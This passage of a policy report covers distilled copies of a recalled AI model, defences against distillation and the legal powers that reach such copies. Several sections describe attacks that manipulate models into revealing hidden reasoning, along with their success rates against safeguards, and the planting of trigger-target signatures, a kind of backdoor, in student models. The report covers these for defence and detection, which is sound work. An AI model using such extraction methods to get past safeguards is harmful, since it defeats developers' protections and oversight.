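AutoTrust's result also came from very little training. The weights changed once for every 16 examples, so 308 examples allowed about 19 updates. The published settings include 50 warm-up steps, during which the updates gradually increase to full size. By those figures, training ended before the warm-up was half finished. AutoTrust credits the quality of its examples, and says that the 308 did better than a noisier set of more than 10,000. So few updates might well teach a model to present its code in the form that the marking program expects, but they are less likely to have taught it much programming.

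AutoTrust also discarded every example longer than 2,048 tokens, although the average example in the collection is about 3,300 tokens long. Anthropic claims that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. If so, the filter removed much of the material that would show that lead, and HumanEval's problems were too short to measure it anyway.

FabGemma's loss measures how closely its predictions match the saved Fable 5 sessions. The loss is an average per token, so a fall from 1.580 to 0.737 means that the typical probability the model gives to Fable 5's next token rose from about 21% to 48%. The copy has learned to write more like the saved sessions, but its maker didn't report whether its code works any better. Some of the improvement must come from learning the sessions' layout, which Gemma 4 would not have learned already. If the 100 test examples were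 selected at random, nearly all of them came from sessions also used in training. AnkitAI's lower loss has the same weakness and may be partly due to GPT-5.5.

For some copies, the starting model makes it even harder to tell which abilities came from Fable 5. lordx64 built *Qwable-v1* from a Qwen model already trained on Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning. cloudyu built *GPT-OSS 120B Fable-5 Distilled* from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was capable before it was trained on Fable 5's outputs. A high score from either copy would therefore reveal little by itself about how much Fable 5 contributed.

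The maker of one experimental copy writes in its description, *Qwen 3.6 27B*, that it "really does look, talk, and plan like fable". The maker also reports that it got worse at some tasks, as had every other Fable 5 copy up to then, because there was so little data. This is close to Gudibande and colleagues' early finding that copies imitate a model's style better than its ability.

Nobody appears to have published an independent test showing that any of these copies comes near Fable 5. srv-sngh's run is the closest to such a test, but it has no score for Gemma 4, so it can't show even that the training helped. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real software repositories, and 29.3% on FrontierCode, a set of demanding programming tasks. None of the results above comes from either test,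 so they can't be used to calculate how much of the gap to Fable 5 the copies closed.

### Carrying on without the source

The copies did outlast the service. Featherless' *gemma-4-12B-coder-fable5-composer2.5-v1* (2026) dates the full weights of v1 to 17 June, five days after Fable 5 went offline. People could run it on their own computers throughout the suspension, and the smallest version took up only 4.5 gigabytes. (Most of the other copies carry no date, and some may have appeared after Fable 5 returned.)

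This is to be expected of a model with its own weights, but the suspension did little to threaten it. Anthropic describes an order about access to two models and mentions no attempt to remove anything trained on their outputs. The case therefore doesn't show what would have happened to the copies if the government had tried to remove them. v1 was also mostly Gemma 4 and Composer 2.5, and retained little of Fable 5.

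The suspension did disrupt the next version, v2. On 14 June yuxinlu1 added a note to v1's description, which interpolators also reproduces. Yuxinlu1 had lost access to Fable 5 and described the data saved beforehand as "honestly a pretty small set". Training mainly on so few examples risked overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples and does worse on new problems. V2 would therefore rely on Composer 2.5 and use the Fable 5 data only as a supplement.

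If access did not return within about a week, yuxinlu1 was considering GLM-5.2 as another source. The note cites a third party's leaderboards on which GLM-5.2 slightly outscored Fable 5, but yuxinlu1 had not tried GLM-5.2 and guessed that it would be slightly worse in practice. The note is weak evidence about the two models' relative ability, but it shows how quickly a copier can turn to a substitute, since yuxinlu1 changed the plan within two days of the shutdown.

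The suspension stopped this maker from collecting new answers from Fable 5, but anyone could still make new copies by downloading the Glint Research collection and training on it. Work on v2 also continued. In the maker's tests, v2 solved about 55% of the tau2-bench telecom problems, compared with about 15% for the original Gemma 4 under the same conditions.

Fable 5 probably contributed little to the gain, since the plan was for Composer 2.5 to supply most of the training data. Some of the gain may also come from v2's greater persistence. yuxinlu1 explains that Gemma 4 tends to give up early and hand the problem to a human, while v2 keeps going. A model can learn persistence from far fewer examples than it would need to learn a new field. *gemma-4-12B-agentic-fable5-composer2.5-v2-3.5x-tau2* acknowledges that v2 does slightly worse than Gemma 4 on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

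None of this shows a copy exceeding Fable 5, and these projects were not serious attempts to build one that would. AutoTrust and FabGemma stopped after supervised fine-tuning, without the reinforcement learning that took the Skywork and Nemotron copies past R1 on some tests. Their makers also had far less material from Fable 5 than the makers of those copies had from R1, and Fable 5 was far more capable than a 12-billion-weight model would normally be.

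The weak public copies are poor evidence of what private ones can do. If MiniMax's earlier switch to a new Claude model was as quick as Anthropic says, a well-funded laboratory could have collected much more in the same three days. A laboratory that had copied Fable 5 without permission would also have little reason to put "Fable" in the name of the result, or to publish it at all.

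## Limiting what can be copied and identifying copies

A recall doesn't affect outputs that other people have already saved, so a developer that wants to limit copying has to act while its model is still in service. It can make the outputs harder to collect or less useful for training. It can also mark them, which doesn't reduce what a copy learns but can help an investigator recognise a model trained on them, even after a recall.

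### Hiding the reasoning

Many developers now withhold reasoning traces because copiers value them. The user sees the final answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning, while the full trace stays encrypted. Copiers then try to get the model to reveal it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in July 2026, whose operators manipulated the model's interactions to extract protected reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database.

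OpenAI has also tested how much a copier loses without the traces. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study in which every training run started from the same student model. Some students learned from what users normally see, which is final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's use of tools. Others learned from the exact traces. The training tasks were programming and defensive cybersecurity. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the students with exact traces usually did better after supervised fine-tuning. When a light round of reinforcement learning followed, they were ahead only at the largest amount of computation tested. With less computation, the other students did better.

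The second result matters more for a recall, because the holder of a copy can keep training it. OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the spread of cyberattack ability. That is reasonable, since a serious attacker would pay for the extra computation. But the study covers one field, and the students without traces evidently learned a good deal too. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* points out that copiers increasingly combine distillation with reinforcement learning, and that researchers disagree about how much each contributes. This makes it hard to say how much a stolen trace helps a copier.

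Withholding reasoning traces also affects ordinary users. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that people who run autonomous systems pay for these tokens and need them. He accepts that a trace isn't always reliable, but says it often gives the first sign that a process is going wrong, and that without it the process may continue until it has done damage.

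### Catching extraction

Developers also try to detect extraction as it happens. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, and uses classifiers to screen requests and replies. Its latest models also tie each reasoning trace to the conversation that produced it. OKDiario reports that OpenAI tested these defences with automated attacks from six different models. Attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

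If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, 100,000 attempts would still yield about 200 traces. Developers therefore also shut down accounts. A single request can look innocent, so they search for patterns across many accounts and close the whole network of them.

Anthropic announced similar measures on 12 October 2026. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists controls on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier, and bans and usage caps for persistent offenders. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claims that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before and that its safety system has a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

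Nobody outside Anthropic has audited these figures, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. The figures cover only Anthropic's own platform, so they don't show whether distillers have moved to other providers. They presumably also leave out tokens taken by distillers Anthropic hasn't noticed.

More importantly, Anthropic measured tokens, not what a student model can learn from them. Suppose a copier used to collect ten million traces and now gets 100,000. Tang and Yen's student models improved with far fewer traces, so 100,000 could still teach a model a great deal. A hundredfold cut would hurt a copier much more if it left only a few hundred traces.

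The effect of a 0.1% false-positive rate depends on how rare extraction is. If 1,000 requests in a million are extraction attempts and the classifier catches them all, it also blocks about 999 legitimate requests, so about half of the requests it blocks are legitimate. Legitimate requests can also resemble extraction attempts. The Frontier Model Forum notes that people have harmless reasons for using the same methods as distillers, such as asking a model to explain how it grades an answer.

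The defences also affect legitimate customers in other ways. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that several developers had to rewrite software that relied on Claude. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. It also admits it doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

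Anthropic accuses Z.ai of extracting cyber capabilities from American models to develop GLM-5.3, whose weights are already public. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If the accusation is true, better safeguards on Claude can limit what goes into the next GLM model but cannot remove the capabilities GLM-5.3 already has.

### Rewriting traces so that they teach less

A developer could also alter a trace before showing it to customers. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second model rewrite each trace so that it still made sense and reached the same answer but was worse training material. To find the best instruction for the rewriter, they had another model propose candidates, trained small stand-in student models on the resulting traces, and kept the instructions that most reduced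 the students' performance.

The source was a 7-billion-weight copy of DeepSeek's R1, and the rewriter was gpt-oss-120b. Students trained on the best rewrites scored below 20% on both GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set. Rewriting reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3% compared with training on the original traces, and stronger students lost more. The rewriter also corrected some of the source's mistakes, which improved the source's answers by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH.

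This improvement is unlikely to carry over to a frontier model. The rewriter had about 17 times as many weights as the source model, and the developer of the strongest model available has no comparable rewriter to correct it. The developer would also have to pay for a second model to process every trace.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) presents an alternative in which the source, as it writes, favours tokens that a stand-in student would learn badly from. Ma and colleagues found that this lowered the source's accuracy and that settings strong enough to work often produced unnatural or incoherent text.

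It is uncertain how well rewriting would hold up against a determined copier. When Ma and colleagues paraphrased the rewritten traces before training, the students did even worse. But on the same two mathematics tests, students that adapt to leading defences can recover substantially more ability than those that train on whatever they receive. Ma and colleagues also worked mainly with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can use correct final answers even when the steps leading to them are useless, and rewriting has to keep those answers correct because customers need them.

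### Training a source to be hard to distil

Zhan and colleagues changed the source model itself. They used reinforcement learning to maximise

task score − β × divergence from the original source + η × divergence from a small stand-in student

The first term keeps the source accurate, and the second keeps it close to its original version. A negative η moves the source towards the small model and makes it easier to learn from, which is how they produced their best copies. To make the source harder to learn from, they set η to 1, since a positive value moves it away from the small model.

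The table gives their results with Qwen3-8B as the source and Qwen3-1.7B as the student. An "ordinary copy" is a student of the original source, trained with the same on-policy method as in the earlier comparison.

| Test | Source before | Source after | Starting model | Ordinary copy | Copy of the altered source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath level 4 | 62.5% | 65.1% | 52.6% | 50.2% | 21.5% |
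| BigMath level 5 | 39.4% | 38.7% | 27.0% | 25.9% | 9.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.7% | 83.9% | 74.4% | 74.0% | 26.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.5% | 68.3% | 29.7% | 45.7% | 12.3% |
| SuperGPQA | 32.1% | 32.6% | 13.5% | 19.7% | 5.4% |

The source kept its ability, but the copy was far worse than the model it started from. On level 4 mathematics, the gap recovered is (21.5 − 52.6) / (62.5 − 52.6) = −3.1.

The source model does worse in subjects that this training leaves out. When Zhan and colleagues altered the Qwen source using only mathematics, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 65.5% to 48.2% and its SuperGPQA score from 32.1% to 19.5%. Paying customers would notice a loss of that size. The loss varies considerably between models, since Gemma-3-12B, altered in the same way, lost less than 3 points on SuperGPQA and nothing on MMLU-Pro.

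The damage to the copy may also be easier to repair than it appears from the scores. The student of the mathematics-altered Qwen source scored 2.6% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing among ten options would score about 10%. A model that does worse than guessing is probably failing to give a usable answer, and a little further training might fix that. The copy in the table still solved 38% of the level 4 problems at least once in 16 attempts, so reinforcement learning would have plenty of correct answers to reinforce. The copier also still has the starting model and, after seeing a score of 21.5%, can discard the copy and try another source.

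These student models learned from the source's token probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would stop an outsider who has only text.

### Marking the outputs

To identify copies later, a developer can watermark its model's outputs with a hidden pattern that a student model picks up in training. Many watermarks work on individual tokens. The developer's model slightly favours tokens on a secret list, and a student trained on enough of its text may come to favour them too.

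Ma and colleagues compared several methods for identifying copies on GSM8K, using 20 test questions per trial. A token watermark identified a small Qwen student in 88% of trials but never identified either of two Llama students. It also cut the source model's accuracy from 88.8% to 71.2%. A method that swaps in synonyms flagged every copy, but it also flagged at least 99% of the models that had never been distilled.

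Ma and colleagues plant a signature by having the rewriter insert an arbitrary link between a trigger and a target into 10% of the traces. A student model trained on these traces tends to write the target when the trigger appears, and otherwise behaves normally. With 20 questions, they detected the signature in 99–100% of trials for all three students, with false alarms in at most 2%. Five questions were enough for two of the students, but with five they detected the signature in Llama-3.2-3B only 55% of the time. The source model's accuracy was 91.0% with the signature, slightly higher than without it.

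Antidistillation fingerprinting adapts antidistillation sampling to identify models trained on a source model's outputs. It uses a stand-in student model to predict which tokens will leave the most detectable pattern in a model trained on them, and makes the source model more likely to produce those tokens.

Investigators can also test a model's lineage without any mark. Comparing weights shows which open-weight model somebody fine-tuned, but a distilled copy gets its original weights from its starting model, not from the model it copies. Such a test would trace yuxinlu1's coding model to Gemma 4 and miss Fable 5. To find the source, an investigator has to compare outputs and check whether the suspect model agrees with the source more than unrelated models do, especially in its mistakes. This requires either a working copy of the source or a large store of its answers, so a developer has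 good reason to keep the weights of a model it recalls.

### A worked test

Suppose a developer planted a signature in its model before recalling it and now suspects that somebody else's model is a copy. The developer can proceed in four steps.

1. State the null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to disprove. Here it is that the suspect never trained on the marked outputs and writes the target only by chance.
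2. Put the trigger to models that certainly had no contact with those outputs. Suppose they write the target in 1% of their answers.
3. Ask the suspect 20 different questions containing the trigger. Suppose it writes the target three times.
4. Calculate the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true.

If the answers are independent, the probability of exactly j targets in 20 answers is

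C(20, j) × 0.01ʲ × 0.99²⁰⁻ʲ

where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of 20. This gives 0.818 for no targets, 0.165 for one and 0.016 for two. The p-value is what remains:

p = 1 − (0.818 + 0.165 + 0.016) = 0.001

A model that isn't a copy would produce three or more targets about once in 1,000 tests. If a suspected copy does so, the probability that the model is a copy also depends on how likely that was before the test, so it isn't necessarily 99.9%.

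The result is very sensitive to the 1% rate. If the developer estimated that rate from one target answer among 100 control answers, the true rate could easily be nearly 5%, and at 5% the p-value rises to 0.075. Control answers are easy to collect, so the developer should collect thousands. Ma and colleagues ran 100 trials for each model, and even zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

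Testing many models also produces false alarms. A developer that tests 500 models that are not copies at a threshold of 0.001 has about a 40% chance of flagging at least one of them. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which turns 0.001 into 0.5. A result of five targets out of 20 would still fall below the threshold, since its p-value is about 0.0000014, or 0.0007 after the correction.

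The answers may not be independent, because a model that tends to give an unusual answer could repeat it 20 times. The developer can avoid this problem by preparing 1,000 equally plausible targets, planting one at random and keeping the other 999 for comparison. If the suspect model was not trained on the marked outputs, the planted target has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one it produces most often.

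### Does a mark survive further training?

This is the case that matters for a recall, and there is little published evidence on it. Ma and colleagues tested whether a copier could remove the signature by filtering the traces, paraphrasing them or using a form of distillation designed to remove watermarks. They could still detect the signature each time, and all three methods made the student models worse at mathematics. But these methods change how a copy is made, and the main experiments don't test whether the signature survives months of reinforcement learning on a finished copy.

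There is reason to expect a planted signature to last, because its trigger would almost never appear in new training data. Further training would therefore not directly weaken the link. A preference for certain tokens is more exposed, because it affects everything the model writes and so everything that further training rewards or penalises. The planted signature could still fade without anybody trying to remove it, because every update changes weights it depends on. It also might not pass to the copy's own copies.

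A developer could find out whether a mark survives further training by making its own marked copy, training it further and testing for the mark at intervals. Until somebody publishes such results for long training runs, a positive test is much more informative than a negative one, because a model that shows no mark may never have learned from the source or may have lost the mark since.

### What identification is for

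Identifying a copy does not change its weights or what it can do, so a watermark is useful only if somebody acts on the test result.

A positive test result can help persuade a host to take the copy down, or support a sanction against the company that made it. But the holder may have trained on a public collection without knowing where it came from, or on text from another copy. The result also doesn't measure how much ability the model gained, and a few marked traces in a large training set might be enough to produce it. A developer that has to reveal the trigger to prove its case can't rely on the same one again, so it needs several.

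Tests can also help a government estimate how far a recalled model has spread. Suppose an agency tests 500 popular models and 30 of them, or 6%, give a positive result. With Ma and colleagues' detection rate of 99% and their highest false-alarm rate of 2%, the estimated share of copies is

(0.06 − 0.02) / (0.99 − 0.02) = 0.041

or about 21 models. The agency still wouldn't know which 21 of the 30 they were without testing those again. If further training has erased some signatures, the true number is higher, and no such survey can include a model that its holder runs privately.

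## Which legal powers reach a copy

To remove a copy against its holder's wishes, a developer or government needs legal power over the holder, the host or the users. Most legal powers over AI apply to one model and bind the company that supplies it. A distilled copy is a different model, usually from a different company, so those powers rarely cover it. A few other powers depend on the data used to train a model, or on a promise the copier made, and these can cover a distilled copy.

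| Power | Whom it binds | Does it extend to a distilled copy? | Does further training change that? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU recall request | The model's provider | Only if the copier counts as a provider too | Only if the training is very large |
| US export order of June 2026 | The developer, and customers who pass on access | No | No |
| FTC deletion order | The company that misused the data | Possibly, by analogy | No |
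| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Developers of the largest models | Not because of the distillation | Only if the training is very large |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers and large computing clusters | No | No |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (a bill) | Foreign copiers | It would punish the copier but leave the copy | No |
| Terms of service | The customer who agreed to them | They give the developer a claim against that customer | No |
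| Gemma 3 licence | Anyone who accepted it | Yes, expressly | No |

### Recall in EU law

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a recall as any measure aiming to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A withdrawal is any measure aiming to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Both definitions depend on a measure's aim, so a provider could legally carry out a recall by writing to everyone who had its system and asking them to stop using it, even if nobody did. The definition of recall also covers only systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a hobbyist with a copy at home.

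These definitions cover AI systems, such as chatbots, not the models inside them. *Article 93* lets the European Commission request that providers restrict a model's supply, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". Article 3 does not separately define recall for models, so the definition for systems is the obvious guide.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider that doesn't comply with a request. The fine can be up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

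The request goes to the provider, who is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A request to recall the source model therefore doesn't bind whoever copied it. It also doesn't bind a website that stores the copy, because the guidelines treat the developer who uploads a model, not the website, as its provider.

A recall of a large model might cover smaller versions that its own developer distilled from it, but it would not cover versions distilled by outsiders. The guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and they mention distillation among the techniques that make one model hard to separate from the next.

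### When a copier becomes a provider

The Commission could instead ask the copier to recall the copy, if the copier is the copy's provider. Someone who trains a model from scratch and markets it is its provider. But most copiers start from another company's open-weight model, and under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

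Suppose a copier takes a starting model with 30 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and trains it on 2 billion tokens of the source's text. The guidelines give 6 × weights × tokens as an approximation of training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP):

starting model: 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

threshold: one-third of that = 9 × 10²³ FLOP

distillation: 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10⁹) = 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

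The distillation uses 2,500 times less compute than the threshold. If the copier then did reinforcement learning with 100 times as much compute as the distillation, the total would still be only 4% of the threshold.

The result can flip if the copier doesn't know the starting model's compute and has no way to estimate it. The guidelines then substitute a fixed figure, which for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The copier's total of about 3.6 × 10²² would just exceed it. (Most copiers could make the estimate, since developers of open-weight models often publish both numbers.)

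This calculation does not include the source's compute. A student trained from another starting model is a modification of that model and contains none of the source's weights, so on the natural reading it isn't a modification of the source. The rules for counting compute support this reading. A developer who builds on existing weights must include the compute used to train those weights, but the guidelines exclude the compute used to train "parent" models in distillation.

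That exclusion can keep a copy below the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses such a risk, which brings duties to test the model, report serious incidents and secure it. A source trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is at 20 times the threshold, while the copy, at about 2.7 × 10²⁴, is well under it, whatever it learned from the source. The compute used to generate private training text does count towards the copy's total, but generating 2 billion tokens with a source that has 500 billion weights would add only about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

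The Commission therefore has no obvious party to send a request about the copy. The source's developer doesn't provide the copy, the copier's training compute falls below the threshold, and the starting model's developer provides only the starting model. The compute test works poorly for distillation because it rests on the assumption that a small amount of training changes a model only slightly, which was not true of Tang and Yen's student models.

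The Commission has some room to deal with this because the compute test is only indicative. A copier who greatly increased a model's hacking ability with little compute could still meet the underlying test of a significant change. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and presents the high threshold as a way to support innovation. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

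### The American export order

The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 was a limit on foreign nationals' access, not a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that had built the models into their own software that they too might have to block foreign staff and contractors, including those who used the models indirectly through an automated tool.

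The order apparently did not cover distilled copies, but a future order could. American export rules already cover some foreign-made goods because their makers used particular American technology, and the government could try to apply the same principle to models. This would be harder for an open-weight copy, since the rules generally exclude software and technology that are already published.

The episode is a weak precedent. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of June but "reserves the right to reevaluate". By then, lawmakers from both parties had demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and the legal technology firm Legion LegalTech had sued.

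### Orders to delete a model

The closest American precedent for reaching models derived from another model comes from consumer protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies delete models as well as the data behind them. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition, and required it to delete the face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, required the company to delete images from its facial-recognition system and the algorithms developed from them, and went further by requiring it to tell third parties to do the same.

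An order in this form depends on the data used, so it applies regardless of whose weights the company started from or how long it trained the model afterwards. If the FTC treated outputs obtained through false accounts like wrongly kept photographs, it could in principle order a company to delete its distilled copy and any later version it had built from that copy.

It would be a considerable stretch, because the earlier cases protected consumers and here the deceived party would be another AI company. Those cases also ended in settlements, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose the terms. And an order binds the company it names. If the FTC made a developer delete a source model built on unlawful data, the order would not reach other people's distilled copies, even though they might retain some of what the source learned from that data.

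### Two state laws that might have covered copies

New York came close to explicitly regulating distilled copies. The legislature's original RAISE Act, a safety law for the most powerful models, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. According to JD Supra, it also covered a model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own compute cost was above $5 million.

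New York's amended RAISE Act no longer covers distilled models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the distillation clause along with the cost threshold. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law applies from 1 January 2027. Someone who spends $6 million distilling a frontier model would have been covered by the original definition but is not covered by the final one, unless the copy itself took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

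The clause would have been of limited use in a recall. The law requires large developers to write and publish safety protocols, and even under the original definition, a recall of the source model would not have automatically extended to the copy. But regulators would have known that some copies existed and who had made them, which they otherwise don't know.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to have the ability to shut down a covered model and its derivatives before they began training it. The bill defined derivatives as copies of the model, including modified and fine-tuned ones, so a student model built from a different starting model would not have counted. The requirement also covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled, apparently because a developer cannot guarantee the shutdown of a copy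 on someone else's computer.

SB 1047 contained one provision that could have stopped a distilled copy, because it applied regardless of where a model came from. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. That would have applied to a large laboratory renting thousands of processors, but not to a hobbyist fine-tuning a model with 12 billion weights.

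### The bills in Congress

The main federal proposal against unauthorised distillation is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* described the draft in April 2026, before the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered it. Under the draft, the government would have to identify organisations in China and Russia that use improper "query-and-copy" techniques on American models. It would then consider sanctioning them under a 1977 emergency-powers law or adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to listed foreign organisations.

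The bill had apparently not become law by 15 November 2026, when Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). She argues that it would give the United States more time to develop its models safely. It might do so by deterring the next campaign or by making it harder for a listed company to buy chips for further training. But a listed company would keep the weights it already has, and anyone who had downloaded published weights would keep their copies.

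A milder bipartisan bill from October would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) help companies counter foreign distillation, according to Johnson (2026), *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Guidance can help a developer protect its outputs, but it doesn't give anyone power over a copy.

Other proposals concern dangerous models in general. A July bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Blocking a model before release would do more to limit copying than any recall,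 because outsiders would have no outputs to save.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by 17 September eleven AI bills had cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act, which would set safety rules for the most powerful models, was still waiting for a hearing in another committee. The package it belongs to would also override state laws on frontier safety, including New York's, for at least three years.

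### Terms of service and licences

Developers of served models mostly rely on contract. OpenAI's terms, for instance, forbid customers from using its output to develop competing models. If a customer breaks the rule, the developer can close the account and sue for damages or for a court order making the customer stop using the outputs. Training the copy further doesn't weaken the claim, because the customer already broke the contract by using the outputs to develop it.

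However, a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and somebody who downloads a public collection of Fable 5 sessions may never have opened an Anthropic account. Copyright binds strangers too, but American law doesn't protect text that a machine wrote without enough human authorship. The developer therefore has few rights over what that person does with the outputs.

Licences for open-weight models vary more. Google's terms for Gemma 3 expressly cover distillation by defining "Model Derivatives" to include a model trained on Gemma's outputs to make it perform like Gemma. If Google ends the agreement because the user has broken it, the user must delete Gemma and its derivatives. On paper this reaches further than any of the public powers described above, but it applies only after a breach, and Google still has to find the user and go to court if the user refuses to delete the models.

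Permissive licences give up this control. Microsoft's team released WizardLM-2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, whose copyright permission is perpetual and irrevocable, so people who already had the model could lawfully keep it and pass it on after Microsoft took it down. DeepSeek released R1 under the similarly permissive MIT licence and expressly allowed distillation, so the Skywork and Nemotron teams needed no further permission to train on its answers.

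EU law gives developers a reason to choose such licences. The AI Act exempts developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify, the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, although the guidelines accept proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety. A recall clause that ended everyone's right to use the model for any purpose would be hard to justify as a restriction of this kind.

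### Is distillation misappropriation?

Bill Huizenga, the congressman behind H.R. 8283, calls model extraction "theft of US intellectual property". The Straits Times also reports that the House committee on China wanted the Commerce Department to treat it as industrial espionage. On this view, a developer spends heavily on a model's abilities, and a copier takes them for the price of the queries. The strongest legal support for this view is that some copiers are said to get the outputs by opening thousands of accounts under false names. American trade-secret law treats misrepresentation as an improper means of obtaining a secret, and using false names in this way looks much like misrepresentation.

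Defenders of distillation reply that the copier is using the product as any customer does, by asking questions and keeping the answers. The same trade-secret law permits reverse engineering, which means studying a product to learn how to make something similar. Critics also point out that AI companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. If a company claimed that its rights pass from its weights, through its outputs, into a student model, authors could more easily claim that their rights pass from their books into the company's weights. This may be one reason developers prefer to argue about terms of service.

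Much of the disagreement comes from treating obtaining a model's outputs by fraud and training on them as one act. Hansen defines distillation as something a company does "using false accounts", which makes it wrongful by definition. Getting outputs by fraud is hard to defend, whatever the copier does with them. Training on text obtained honestly is much closer to ordinary use, and the industry accepts a good deal of it. The Straits Times says developers tolerate distillation for smaller, less advanced systems, and the Frontier Model Forum wants safeguards that don't interfere with legitimate research.

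Winning this argument would settle less about a recall than either side suggests. A court that found a copy was misappropriated could order the defendant to pay damages or stop using the model, but the weights would still work for anyone the order didn't cover.

### Jurisdiction, anonymity and proof

The AI Act applies to providers anywhere in the world if they put a general-purpose model on the EU market. A foreign provider must normally appoint a representative in the EU, whom the Commission can deal with. But a provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from this duty, unless the model poses systemic risk. A copier outside the EU could therefore release a distilled model under such a licence without appointing a representative, if the model's compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act also counts supply to the market only when it is part of a commercial activity,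 so somebody who posts a copy purely as a hobby may not be a provider at all.

Many copiers are known only by a username. A host such as Hugging Face may hold an email address, which a court can order it to hand over, but the address may not lead to a real name. In practice the host is the easier target because it has offices and a reputation to protect.

A claimant must also prove more than a technical test can show. A planted signature may establish beyond reasonable doubt that a model learned from the source, but not who collected the outputs, whether that person had accepted the terms, or whether the present holder knew of the copying. A developer suing for breach of contract would need evidence linking the defendant to particular accounts, so it should keep its account records when it recalls a model. To claim damages for lost business, it would also have to show how much the outputs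 contributed to the copy, which may be impossible if the copy began from a strong model and had months of further training.

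## Deciding on a release when a recall cannot be relied on

A developer that can't count on recalling every copy of its model has to do more of its safety work before release. It has to estimate what a recall would achieve and what others could make from the model, and decide who should get access first.

### What a safety case can claim

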